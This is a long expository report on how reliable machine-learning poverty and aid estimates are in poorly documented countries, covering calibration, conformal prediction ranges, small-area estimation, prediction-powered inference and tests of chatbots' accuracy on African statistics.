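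These simulations also favored the method, because the outcomes depended closely on climate and in the same way everywhere. Poverty is less closely related to satellite data, and Meyer and Pebesma expect the index to track errors less well in such cases. A single unusual training case can make a whole region look supported. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes a partial remedy, which is to count the training cases within the cut-off distance. The importance weights come from the training region, so the index can give too little weight to an input that matters only in the new region. The index would also classify the coastal district with the donated roofs as supported, because the district's inputs look like those of rich villages.

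### Unusual images and disagreeing models

Detectors of unusual images usually compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each image, rather than raw pixels, because two pictures of the same village can differ in almost every pixel. An image counts as unusual if its embedding is far from those of the training images. According to *Predicting out-of-domain performance under geographic distribution shifts*, some distances between embeddings of images and locations can serve as a proxy for a model's performance in a new region, even without labels. But a detector may flag harmless differences, such as a different season, and miss important ones if the network discards the relevant detail.

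Other developers train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Meyer and Pebesma show why this can fail with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Each tree predicts the average of a group of training cases. Beyond the range of the training data, each tree repeats a value from the edge of that range, so the spread between the trees' predictions stays the same however far outside the range a new place is. In their European example, the spread did not follow the true errors, while the dissimilarity index correlated with them at 0.71.

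Agreement between models is more reassuring if they learned from different sources. Different sources can be hard to find. The population grids in the dam study, for example, all depended on censuses.

### Leaving out whole countries

A developer with labels from many countries can train the model on all but one country and test it on the one left out. Of these checks, only this one can reveal that inputs relate to outcomes differently there, because it compares predictions with true values from a country outside the training data.

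A model can pass a test on randomly chosen villages more easily than a test on whole areas left out of its training data. Chi and colleagues give the example of a town that spans two grid cells. If one cell is in the training data and the other is in the test, a model can do well by recognising the town. Algama and colleagues measured the difference in Sri Lanka, where they used phone and satellite data to find the poorest quarter of 13,985 small administrative units. Their model found 87.0% of these units when they tested it on random units and 82.9% when they held out whole divisions. They then left out one province at a time and looked for the poorest quarter within it. The model found 94.4% of these units in Western Province but only 46.1% in conflict-affected Northern Province, where picking at random would have found 25%.

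Similar countries are the best source of training data. Chi and colleagues found that a model trained in one country worked best in its neighbours and in countries with similar characteristics. Giving a model latitude and longitude can help within surveyed countries, but *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025) points out that such models fail to generalise to new ones. *MMEarth-Bench* (2026) tested a range of models trained on huge collections of satellite images and found that they still generalised poorly to new regions on environmental tasks.

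Testing a model on countries left out of its training data probably overstates how well it will work in the countries that most need it. The test can only use countries that had a survey. A country may lack one because war kept the interviewers out, and war also changes how people live. An average over countries can also hide poor results, so an official should ask for the worst result and for the results in the countries most like her own. Many such tests report only accuracy, so she should also ask how often claims made at 80% confidence proved correct in the left-out countries.

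### A test of calibration on degraded images

If a model's confidence fell wherever its accuracy did, officials could treat low confidence as a warning. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens with 16 encoders, the networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Eight were geospatial foundation models, which developers train once on satellite or aerial images and then reuse for many tasks. Seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a simple baseline with no learning. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a small model on top of each.

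The researchers used nine datasets. Four require one label for the whole image, such as a type of land use, and five require a label for every pixel, for example to outline fields or buildings. They then degraded the test images with simulated sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. They also added simulated cloud to the four whole-image datasets.

On clean whole images, the satellite encoders averaged 85% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034, and the photograph encoders averaged 84% and 0.038. Across all 16 encoders, accuracy fell to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth, but confidence fell much less. At the third level, ECE rose to 0.40 for the satellite encoders and 0.24 for the photograph encoders. The satellite encoders had the higher average ECE at every level of all three kinds of degradation.

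A buyer could not have found the safest encoder by comparing results on clean images, because the encoders' calibration ranking on those images was almost unrelated to their ranking at the third level of cloud. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means complete agreement and values near 0 mean no relationship.

The satellite encoders may have done worse because their embeddings changed less when the images changed. The small model on top would then have received nearly the same numbers as before and given nearly the same confidence. The evidence is only a correlation across encoders, and Panopticon is a clear exception because it had stable embeddings but was the least overconfident. If the explanation is right, detectors that look for unusual embeddings would also work less well, though Lehmann and colleagues still think they are more promising than relying on confidence.

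They also tried some common remedies on the four whole-image datasets. The simplest, temperature scaling, adjusts a classifier's confidence with a single number. The classifier computes a score for each class, divides all the scores by a constant T, and converts the results into probabilities. The developer chooses T to fit a set of labelled images. If two classes score 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88% without scaling and 73% with T = 2. The same class still ranks first, so accuracy doesn't change. The researchers fitted T on 400 clean images per dataset, which contained no information about the effect of cloud. At the third level of cloud, the satellite encoders' average ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403.

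Averaging five separately trained classifiers reduced ECE for most encoders at that level, but usually only slightly. A Gaussian-process probe had a larger effect. It replaces the small classifier with one based on many functions that fit the training data, so its confidence can drop where those functions differ. The probe roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. It would probably worsen calibration for an agency whose images are mostly clear.

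Having the models abstain on their least confident 10% of answers raised the accuracy of the rest on clean images, but the gain shrank to nothing as the images got worse. This test is somewhat harsh, because when 85% of answers are wrong, withholding 10% of answers, all of them wrong, raises accuracy only from 15% to about 17%. But a broader measure of how poorly confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also rose about fivefold under cloud. In about one case in ten, the image's embedding had moved a long way and the classifier was wrong with more than 90% confidence, so a rule that withholds answers below 90% confidence would miss all of these errors.

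These results concern clouds and sensor faults, not a move to another country. Clouds remove information from an image but leave its label correct, whereas a clear image from a new country can mislead a model because the same buildings or crops mean something different there. The ECE of 0.40 therefore doesn't estimate the calibration error of a model trained abroad. It may also be too high for wealth maps, whose builders can choose clear images, as Pettersson and colleagues did. The study still shows that good calibration on familiar data can disappear on unfamiliar data, and that a correction fitted on the familiar data may not restore it.

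There is little evidence on how well models stay calibrated under real changes in conditions. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner tested eight geospatial models on real changes of place, time and sensor. They found that performance was about 20% worse, but they did not measure calibration. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on geospatial foundation models and found no calibration measure in any of them.

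A small medical test shows how poorly calibrated models can be when applied to a new population. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to predict kidney disease using data from a hospital in Vellore, India, and applied them to 97 patients in Boston. The share with kidney disease was 62.5% in the Indian data and 23.7% in Boston. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.022 or less to between 0.68 and 0.76, about what a model would score by declaring nearly everyone ill with near certainty. The different base rate was only part of the cause, since seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston and Eniolade filled them in with typical Indian values.

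### A support record for each region

Eniolade also scored the models on eight criteria for readiness, and none passed. Most of those criteria require labelled cases from the new setting, which a ministry in a data-sparse state may not have. It can still ask for a support record, which has one page per region listing the data behind the aid's estimates and what nobody has checked. The table shows an example for the ministry's 400 remote localities, with invented entries.

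| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Send relief or hold back; action threshold 20% |
| What the labels measure | Need for relief, judged from household food surveys |
| Labels from this region | 9 localities, all from 2014 |
| Labels from elsewhere | 310 documented localities, 2023–2025 |
| Input data | Rainfall and satellite images from this season; no clear image for 30 localities |
| Area of applicability | 240 of 400 localities inside; error figure comes from leaving out whole districts |
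| Unusual images | 70 localities flagged, 20 of them inside the area of applicability |
| Disagreement between models | Typically 8 percentage points; all models share the same labels |
| Test on left-out regions | Claims at 80% came true 71% of the time on average, 52% in the worst region |
| Base rate | Assumed equal to that of documented localities; not checked |
| Reasons the signs may differ | District staff report donated metal roofs along the coast |
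| Local check of confidence | None |
| Use in this region | Show 220 estimates marked "confidence not checked here"; give none for the other 180 |
| Responsible | Name, date and next review |

These rows should not be combined into a single score. Being inside the area of applicability doesn't make a locality's estimate reliable if an aid agency supplied its roofs, and without local labels, the ministry will learn where the roofs came from only from people who know the district. Any check that nobody has carried out should be marked as not done, because a reader could mistake a blank entry for a pass.

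The record also helps decide where to send interviewers. Meyer and Pebesma suggest collecting new samples in places with a high dissimilarity index. Some interviews should still take place in localities that look familiar, since a changed relation can go unnoticed there. Pettersson and colleagues advise budgeting for a small, recent survey in every region where a model is used. A builder can also use the labels from that survey to correct the aid's prediction intervals.

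## Setting ranges that hold when local data are few

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, often 90%. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. The ranges a model produces by itself are often too narrow. Conformal prediction sets the width from the model's errors on labelled cases it was not trained on, so even a small survey can help.

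### How conformal prediction works

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual version, split conformal prediction. The developer splits the labelled cases in two, trains the model on one part and measures its errors on the other, called the calibration set. Suppose the relief ministry wants a 90% range for the share of households short of food in each remote locality. It already has a trained model, and a survey has just measured that share in 50 of the localities, chosen at random.

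1. Run the model on the 50 surveyed localities.
2. Find the absolute error in each, which is the gap between the predicted and the measured share.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 51 (one more than the number of labels) by 0.9 and round up. This gives 46, so take the 46th smallest error. Say it is 18 percentage points.
5. For every other remote locality, report the prediction plus or minus 18 points.

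A locality with a prediction of 35% therefore gets a range of 17% to 53%.

The method works because, if the new locality comes from the same population as the 50, its error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 51 when all the errors are sorted together. The probability that it is among the 46 smallest is therefore 46/51, or 90.2%. This is true however the model makes its predictions, so it holds for a bad model too. But a bad model has larger errors, so its ranges may be too wide to use.

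Adding the same 18 points everywhere is crude, since some places are harder to predict than others. The quantile version starts from a model that estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles for each place. The developer trains the upper estimate with a penalty of 0.95 for each point by which the truth exceeds it and 0.05 for each point by which the truth falls below it. The average penalty is lowest when the truth exceeds the estimate only 5% of the time. For the lower estimate, the developer swaps the two penalties.

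These percentiles can also be wrong, so the developer checks them on the calibration set. If the model gives 20% to 40% and the truth is 46%, the score is 6, the distance outside the range. If the truth is 37%, the score is −3, because 37% is 3 points inside the nearer end. The developer again takes the 46th smallest of the 50 scores and moves both ends of the range outward by that amount. If that score is 5, the range becomes 15% to 45%. A negative score would shrink the range. Ranges for difficult places stay wider than ranges for easy ones.

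### When the labels do not represent the new cases

Both versions assume that labelled and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the joint probability of the data. A random sample of the remote localities meets this condition. Labels from another country, from ten years ago or only from villages that interviewers could reach by car probably do not.

Coverage can fall sharply when the assumption fails. Eniolade also put 90% conformal ranges on the kidney-disease models trained in India. Four of the five models reached the target on Indian patients held out from training, but in Boston coverage was between 21% and 25% for all five. Coverage also fell under a milder shift when *GeoDose-CP* (2026) tested ranges on satellite data from coal mines in New South Wales. It was 89.6% with randomly chosen test points. When test points were kept at a distance from the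 training points, it fell to 83.8%, although the average range was more than twice as wide.

A change in base rates alone can make coverage miss its target. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed this by resampling a test set so that the classes appeared in different proportions. A method can reach 90% coverage overall by nearly always covering common classes and seldom covering a rare one, so coverage drops if the rare class becomes common. The paper's remedy is a new, representative calibration set for each place of use.

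A buyer also should not accept the spread of results over repeated random splits of the data as a substitute for an uncertainty range. Algama and colleagues point out that this spread measures how sensitive the results are to the split and leaves out uncertainty from new census data or the passage of time.

Even with exchangeable cases, the 90% is an average. Like calibration, it can hold overall and fail in the remote localities.

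### What 9, 50 or 100 labels can support

With eight labels, step 4 gives 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth error, so only an infinitely wide range keeps the 90% guarantee. A finite range needs at least nine labels, and with exactly nine, the largest error sets the width. The support record for the ministry's remote region listed nine labels, all from 2014, so the ministry could compute a range but would have little reason to trust it.

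Even with a larger survey, coverage depends partly on which localities are chosen. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the surveys the ministry might have run, but the ministry runs only one. If the model happens to do unusually well in the 50 chosen localities, the ranges will be too narrow everywhere else. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how much coverage varies between surveys. With 50 labels, true coverage follows a Beta(46, 5) distribution, with a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

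| Local labels | Error that sets the width | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Largest | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 0.9 points | Almost none |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 labels for most purposes, which few ministries in data-sparse states could collect in a single region. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter guarantee for smaller datasets. The user chooses a minimum coverage and how sure to be of reaching it. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage with 50 labels, a ministry would set the range using the 49th smallest error instead of the 46th. With fewer than 29 labels, no finite range would meet that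 guarantee.

This makes the ranges wider, and the extra width depends on one or two of the worst errors in the sample. If the ranges become too wide to be useful, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest asking for less coverage or less certainty. With the usual choice of the 46th error, the ministry can already be 98% sure of at least 80% coverage, and printing that may be more honest than printing "90%".

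### Reweighting labels from elsewhere

A ministry without enough local labels can try to weight foreign or old ones so that they resemble its own cases. Suppose it has 100 labels from documented localities, of which 80 are near a main road and 20 are not. Among the remote localities, 20% are near a main road and 80% are not. Each label near a road gets a weight of 20/80, or 0.25, and each of the others gets 80/20, or 4. The width of the range is roughly the error below which 90% of the total weight lies.

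Uneven weights make the labels less informative. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 10,000/325, so the 100 labels are equivalent to about 31 equally weighted ones. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that even this figure can mislead. In three examples with the same effective sample size, the variance of coverage differed by a factor of about two, and it was highest when the extra weight fell on cases with large errors. A ministry should expect this higher variance if remote places are the hardest to predict.

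Reweighting is valid only if the inputs have shifted but their relation to the outcome has not. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) states this assumption formally. Reweighting would therefore not correct for the donated metal roofs on the coast. It also requires some labelled localities that resemble the remote ones, since no weights can help without them. Someone must also estimate the weights, usually from the same images that the model uses.

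*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested reweighting on satellite predictions of household wealth in nine countries held out from training. The test measured how often each method exceeded a set error limit, and up to 5% of the time was acceptable. Across random re-splits of the data, two methods without weights exceeded the limit 26% and 29% of the time, an ordinary reweighted method 19%, and a more cautious reweighted method 1.6%. The cautious method's ranges were about 14% longer than those of the ordinary reweighted one. The comparison is slightly unfair to the ordinary method, which is designed to meet the limit only on average. It also favors reweighting in general, because the test dropped re-splits with too little overlap.

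Other methods are designed to make confidence robust to shifts without any labels from the new place. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models to compare many of these methods on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospitals, scanners and locations. Methods designed for shifts did not clearly beat simple ones. Adding some unrelated pictures, here photographs of textures, to the calibration set helped single models most. With those pictures, even temperature scaling, which in its plain form had failed on cloudy satellite images, did at least as well as a newer method built for shifts. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were also better calibrated, as were averages of several models, although the texture pictures often made the averages' calibration worse.

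But better calibration under a shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. The study also measured confidence in categories, not the coverage of ranges, and its eight tasks were medical or used everyday and wildlife pictures. For a wealth map, the results are a reason to try averaging several models and to doubt any seller who claims to correct for shifts without local data.

### Calibrating each region separately

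If the ministry has labels from several regions, it can run the conformal procedure separately for each one. The guarantee then holds within each region, provided that the region's labels represent it. This takes more survey work, since ten regions with 50 labels each require 500 labels, and a region with only eight gets no finite range. The guarantee also doesn't extend to groups within a region, so a province's ranges could hold in its towns but fail in its fishing villages.

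Pooling data across regions reduces the need for local labels, but the overall results can hide regions where the method does poorly. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) classified satellite images from around the world into 62 types of land use, with continents as the source regions. The method gives a set of possible types for each image instead of a range. The sets included the correct type for 88.6% of images, against a target of 90%, and a typical set had about seven types. This coverage rate was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, but lower in Asia and Europe.

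*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) aims to reach the target coverage in every source region at once. On a similar task, calibrating on a single region could give more than 90% coverage overall but still too little in the worst region. Calibrating on a region with scarce data gave larger prediction sets and better worst-case coverage than calibrating on one with plenty. The paper's combined method came close to the target in the worst region with smaller sets than either. Its guarantee covers any mixture of the source regions, so it does not extend to a country that resembles none of them.

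### Borrowing strength through small-area estimation

National statistical offices have long had to produce figures for districts where a survey reached only a few households. Small-area estimation combines the district's own survey result with a model's prediction from data such as the census, and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. The United States uses such estimates of county poverty to distribute federal money, which came to more than $14 billion in 2013, according to *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026).

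Suppose a survey puts a district's poverty rate at 60%, with a typical sampling error of 12 points, and the model predicts 40%, with a typical error of 6 points. The weight on the survey is 6²/(6² + 12²), or 0.2, so the combined estimate is 44%. Its typical error is 5.4 points, smaller than either source's. Without such a model, a survey can give absurd results. *Multidimensional Poverty Mapping for Small Areas* (2025) reports that in Meegahakivula, Sri Lanka, the survey alone implied a poverty rate of zero because it had sampled one person, who was not poor.

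The method assumes that districts differ from the model's predictions by about the same typical amount. A district that is very unlike the others breaks this assumption. If the true rate in the example is 60%, perhaps because fighting has cut the district off, the 90% range of about 35% to 53% misses it. The ranges may hold on average across all districts but fail in the ones that most need help. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls coverage in each area a remaining challenge. A district with no surveyed households gets only the model's prediction.

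Conformal prediction can partly fix this. Bersson and Hoff (2022), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas*, use the model that borrows strength only to decide which values are plausible, and use the area's own observations to set the range. Coverage then holds in each area even if the model is wrong, and the ranges are as small as possible if it is right. However, their range covers one further observation, such as the radon level in another house, not the area's average. Zhang and Tuoto (2026), in *Conformal confidence intervals with an application to small area estimation*, propose a conformal method for unknown expected values, which is closer to what a ministry needs.

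Small-area estimates are difficult to check in any country. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* notes that there is often no outside survey or census to compare them with, and that statistical agencies may release only area summaries.

### Correcting an average with a small survey

Sometimes an official needs one figure for a whole province. Prediction-powered inference takes the average of a model's predictions for every village and corrects it by the average error in a small survey. In symbols, the estimate is

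mean of all predictions + mean of (true value − prediction) in the survey.

Suppose a model's predictions of a wealth index average 35 across a province's 5,000 villages, and a survey of 100 randomly chosen villages shows that the predictions there are 4 points too high on average. The corrected estimate for the province is 31. Its range depends mainly on how much the model's errors vary. If the standard deviation is 20 points for true wealth and 10 for the model's errors, the survey alone gives a 95% range of ±3.9 points, and the survey combined with the model gives ±2.0. A survey without the model would need about 400 villages to get the same range.

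If the surveyed villages are a random sample of the province, the estimate is right on average, however poor the model is. A model from abroad can therefore be used safely, but its larger and more variable errors reduce the gain. A bad enough model makes the range wider than it would be using the survey alone. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a weight calculated from the survey data, which is near zero for a useless model.

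Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, also adapt the foreign model to the new place. Labels used to learn a correction can't then give a fair measure of the corrected model's errors. The method therefore divides the survey into groups, say five groups of 40, learns a correction from four and measures the remaining error on the fifth. It repeats this with each group held out in turn, so every label serves both purposes but never at the same time. It then sets separate weights for the original model and the correction.

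They tried this on satellite predictions of average wealth in ten African countries that had supplied no training data. The predictions averaged 0.115 on a standardised scale, while the true average was −0.049, so using them uncorrected would have made the countries look too rich. With 200 labels, PPI++ gave a range 57% as wide as the survey alone did, and the new method gave one 53.5% as wide. Most of the narrowing came from combining the predictions with a survey, and the adaptation added a little. Those labels covered ten countries, so a ministry would need a similar number of its own to expect the same result.

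Vadlamani and colleagues prove that their method does no worse than using the survey alone, but the proof applies only as the number of labels grows large. On the wealth data and a set of hospital images, coverage ranged from 88% to 99% against a target of 95%. In a test that ranked chatbots from few labels, the methods that used predictions became unstable. The method's range also applies only to the average across villages, so an average of 31 ± 2 is compatible with individual villages at 5 and at 80.

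### Poverty ranges for African neighbourhoods

*Beyond Point Predictions*, published in August 2026, shows how wide the range for a single place can be. Pettersson and colleagues used a quantile model, which could estimate any percentile of wealth. For each of about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, they gave the model up to 25 images with little cloud and a series of night-light images, all covering a 6.72 km square. The labels came from the Demographic and Health Surveys.

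The team divided the neighbourhoods into five groups, far enough apart that no image in one group overlapped an image in another. In each round they trained on three groups, used the fourth to set the conformal correction and tested on the fifth. The model's own 90% ranges contained the true value only 79.5% of the time. The correction raised this to 90.0%.

The median corrected range was 28.7 points wide on the 100-point index. A range of that width centred on the average neighbourhood runs from 18.1 to 46.8. It includes both homes with basic floors and few durable goods and homes with televisions and refrigerators, and nearly 40% of neighbourhoods in the data fall within it. The model explains 75% of the variation in wealth (an R² of 0.75), but its typical error is still half as large as the typical spread of wealth. Eight earlier studies reported an R² between 0.56 and 0.76, so reliable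 ranges for their models would be about as wide or wider.

The correction used more than 13,000 labels in each round, so the study confirms that the method works with plenty of data but doesn't test it with only 50 labels.

### Below the line, above it or indeterminate

An official who must decide whether a neighbourhood is poor doesn't need to know its exact wealth. Pettersson and colleagues set a poverty line of 20 and classified neighbourhoods as below it, above it or indeterminate. The simplest method is to take an ordinary conformal range and classify a neighbourhood as above or below the line only when the whole range lies on one side. This is more cautious than necessary, because the range is wide enough to cover errors that would not change the classification.

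Their own rule, conformalized thresholding, handles each kind of mistake separately. To protect poor neighbourhoods, they use only the labelled neighbourhoods at or below the line, adjusting the model's low estimate until it exceeds the line for at most 5% of them. A new neighbourhood counts as "above" if its adjusted low estimate is above the line. They then take the labelled neighbourhoods that are truly above the line but that this step did not count as "above", and adjust the high estimate in the same way. A new neighbourhood counts as "below" if its adjusted high estimate is below the line. All others are indeterminate.

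| Method | Poor neighbourhoods placed above the line | Other neighbourhoods placed below it | Answered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Model's own ranges | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Ordinary conformal ranges | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Conformalized thresholding | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

With both error rates held at 5%, the rule decided twice as many cases as ordinary conformal ranges did. The model's own ranges also stayed within the limits here, but they aren't guaranteed to do so elsewhere.

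The 5% is a share of the poor neighbourhoods and is easily confused with the share of "above" answers that are wrong. Suppose 400 of the ministry's 1,000 localities need relief and the rule wrongly clears 20 of them by answering "above". If it clears 300 localities in total, about 7% of those need relief, which is below the ministry's 20% threshold for action, so the ministry is right to hold back. If it clears only 60, a third of them need relief and the ministry should send it to all 60. The official therefore needs to consider both the error rate and the number of places the rule clears.

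### Surveying only the uncertain places

Pettersson and colleagues extended the rule into a procedure for distributing aid, called SAFE. The official first sets the largest share of eligible neighbourhoods that may go without aid. Neighbourhoods that the rule places above the line get nothing, those it places below get aid without a visit, and interviewers visit those it cannot place to check whether they are eligible. To set how much confidence is required to give aid without a visit, SAFE tests the possible settings on the labelled data and keeps the one that leaves the most money per eligible recipient.

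Suppose a country has 1,000 neighbourhoods, 250 of them eligible for aid, and a budget of 100,000. Each visit to check eligibility costs 100. Splitting the budget among all the neighbourhoods would give each one 100, while visiting them all would leave nothing for aid. If officials using SAFE rule out 500 neighbourhoods (12 of them wrongly), give aid directly to 100 and visit the other 400, of which 150 turn out to be eligible, the visits cost 40,000. The remaining 60,000 provides 240 for each of the 250 recipients.

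The team simulated the procedure for 17 countries with surveys completed after 2020, using models trained only on other countries. They counted the poorest quarter of each country's surveyed neighbourhoods as eligible. Across permitted exclusion rates from 0 to 30%, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible recipient on average than any other workable strategy. As the permitted rate rose, it came closer to the results of a perfectly informed strategy. On the resulting maps, poor rural areas mostly got aid directly, while many smaller cities and city outskirts needed a visit.

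SAFE's advantage over a full survey shrinks as the budget grows. The simulations, like the made-up case, assumed that visiting every neighbourhood would cost as much as the entire programme, which makes a full survey look as bad as possible. With ten times the budget, a full survey in the made-up case would leave 3,600 per eligible neighbourhood. SAFE would provide 3,840, only 7% more, and would still miss 12 neighbourhoods that a full survey would find. SAFE also treats eligibility as all or nothing, so excluding a destitute neighbourhood counts the same as excluding one that barely qualifies.

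Pettersson and colleagues say their guarantees hold on average over the whole population, but not necessarily for each group within it, such as one region or rural areas alone. The guarantees also require labels that represent the places where the ranges will be used, so the team advises running a small survey in each region and repeating it as conditions change. Their 2021 wealth map of Africa does not meet this requirement because its labels come from older surveys that shift the recorded locations to protect privacy. They call the map's ranges descriptive and say that nobody has established their coverage.

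For a 5% limit, their proof requires at least 20 labelled neighbourhoods on each side of the line. If 40% of the ministry's remote localities need relief, a random survey of 50 would find about 20 that do, which is barely enough. The most misleading of those 20 would then set the bound, leaving about a one in eight chance that the rule misses more than 10% of the localities in need. If only a tenth need relief, the ministry would have to survey about 200 localities to find 20.

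## What language models know about poorly documented countries

Conformal ranges are calculated from a model's past errors. There is no record of such errors for a question a budget officer has just typed into a chatbot, so she has to judge the answer by how often similar answers have been right. Researchers have tested what chatbots know about poor countries and how well chatbots' confidence matches their accuracy, but mostly in separate studies.

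### The same questions about Nigeria, the UK and the US

A chatbot can get a Nigerian fact wrong because it never learned the fact, or because it learned it in English and can't retrieve it when asked in Yorùbá. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate these two causes. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the total fertility rate (the average number of children per woman). The team asked the same questions about Nigeria, the UK and the US in five languages and compared the answers with official statistics. It tested six large general models and two small ones adapted to Nigerian languages. The table shows the average accuracy of all eight models for questions in each language.

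| Questions about | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| UK | 49.2% | 44.9% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| US | 50.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% | 33.5% | 26.6% |

In English, the models were about 30 percentage points less accurate on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the UK and the US. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by another 9 points on Nigeria and by more than 20 on the UK and the US, where it had started higher. The three strongest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) scored between 66% and 79% on the UK and US questions in English. No model scored above 31% on the Nigeria questions in any language.

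The team also asked the Nigerian questions in the four Nigerian languages but requested answers in English. Average accuracy changed by less than two points in each language, so the models were not simply failing to express facts they had learned. The two adapted models got only 15% and 11% right in English. They are far smaller than the others, so their scores don't prove that adaptation is useless. Still, a ministry should not assume that a chatbot that writes good Hausa has learned Nigeria's statistics.

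Afolabi and colleagues think the cause is how governments publish these figures. Most are in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mainly from running text. The age of the figures seems to matter less, since the models did no better on the 2006 census (9.2%) than on a 2024 survey (8.6%), though only three questions concern that census. A bigger weakness is that 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one document, the 2024 Demographic and Health Survey report. The Nigerian score therefore depends heavily on whether the models had learned the contents of that report.

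### Right about capitals, wrong about figures

A second test, which drew on many more sources, had 118 to 125 English questions on each of Africa's 54 countries. Claude Opus 5 got 96% of the questions on culture right, 98% of those on politics and 26% of those on statistics. Its overall accuracy ranged from 29% for Chad to 58% for Morocco. About a fifth of the questions on each country concerned culture and politics. If the model got nearly all of those right for every country, it got only about one in ten of the statistical questions right for Chad and about half for Morocco.

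An official who tries out such a chatbot will probably start with things she already knows. If it is 97% accurate on leaders, parties and landmarks, it has a 74% chance of answering ten such questions correctly. It would answer ten questions about her country's statistics just as fluently, but get only two or three right on average. She is unlikely to notice the errors, because she usually asks for figures she doesn't have. She therefore judges the chatbot mostly by the questions it answers best. A fairer trial would use figures from a statistical report she already has.

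These scores measure recall and don't show whether a model admits what it doesn't know. The prompt asked for the answer alone, without qualifiers such as "roughly" or "as of 2018", and refusals were graded as wrong. A model that declined three quarters of the statistical questions would therefore have scored the same as one that invented figures for them. The grading also didn't account for the size of an error, so a figure a few points off counted the same as one off by half. Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, graded the answers, and no human checked its grades.

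Language models still seem to be less accurate about poorer countries even when a rough estimate would do. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that models' estimates of public opinion were closer to the truth in countries with higher incomes and more internet users. The relation was modest, with income explaining between 11% and 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model. Models can also fail to give correct figures for rich countries when those figures are rarely published. Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* describes a test in which most chatbots gave a wrong figure for the UK's GDP in 1973 or refused to answer.

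### Writing a query instead of a number

A model could look up a public figure that it has not learned. But Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) show in *StatGPT*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, that giving a chatbot the right document may not be enough. They asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, with data from the latest *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's regular forecast report.

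Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, reports that 34% of the output was correct when the team entered the prompt ten times in one conversation, and 17% when they used ten separate conversations. When they loaded the report itself and asked five times, 14% was correct. The output covered seven of the best-documented economies in the world, so missing data cannot explain the errors.

Five prompts are too few to show that loading the report made matters worse, and newer versions of ChatGPT may do better. Web search seems to help. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude 4.5 Opus correctly answered 31% of factual questions from memory and 73% of a separate set with web search. The best model in that comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, still got 16% of the search questions wrong.

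Tebrake and colleagues call the wrong figures that language models give "dangerously 'reasonable'". In an example from IMF slides (2025), a chatbot asked about debt gave 117.1, while the *World Economic Outlook* had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The chatbot's figure lies between the two, so an official could not have caught the error by asking whether the figure looked plausible.

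The IMF's remedy is to stop the model from producing the number at all:

1. The official asks a question in ordinary language.
2. The model turns it into a database query that names the indicator, the country and the year.
3. The statistical agency's database runs the query.
4. The aid prints the published figure unchanged.

Tebrake and colleagues say this kind of query returns the exact published figure every time. But the query has to be right. If an official wants gross debt and the query is for net debt, she will get the exact figure for the wrong measure. She can see the mistake if the aid prints the query beside the figure, but she has nothing to inspect if the model recalls the figure from memory.

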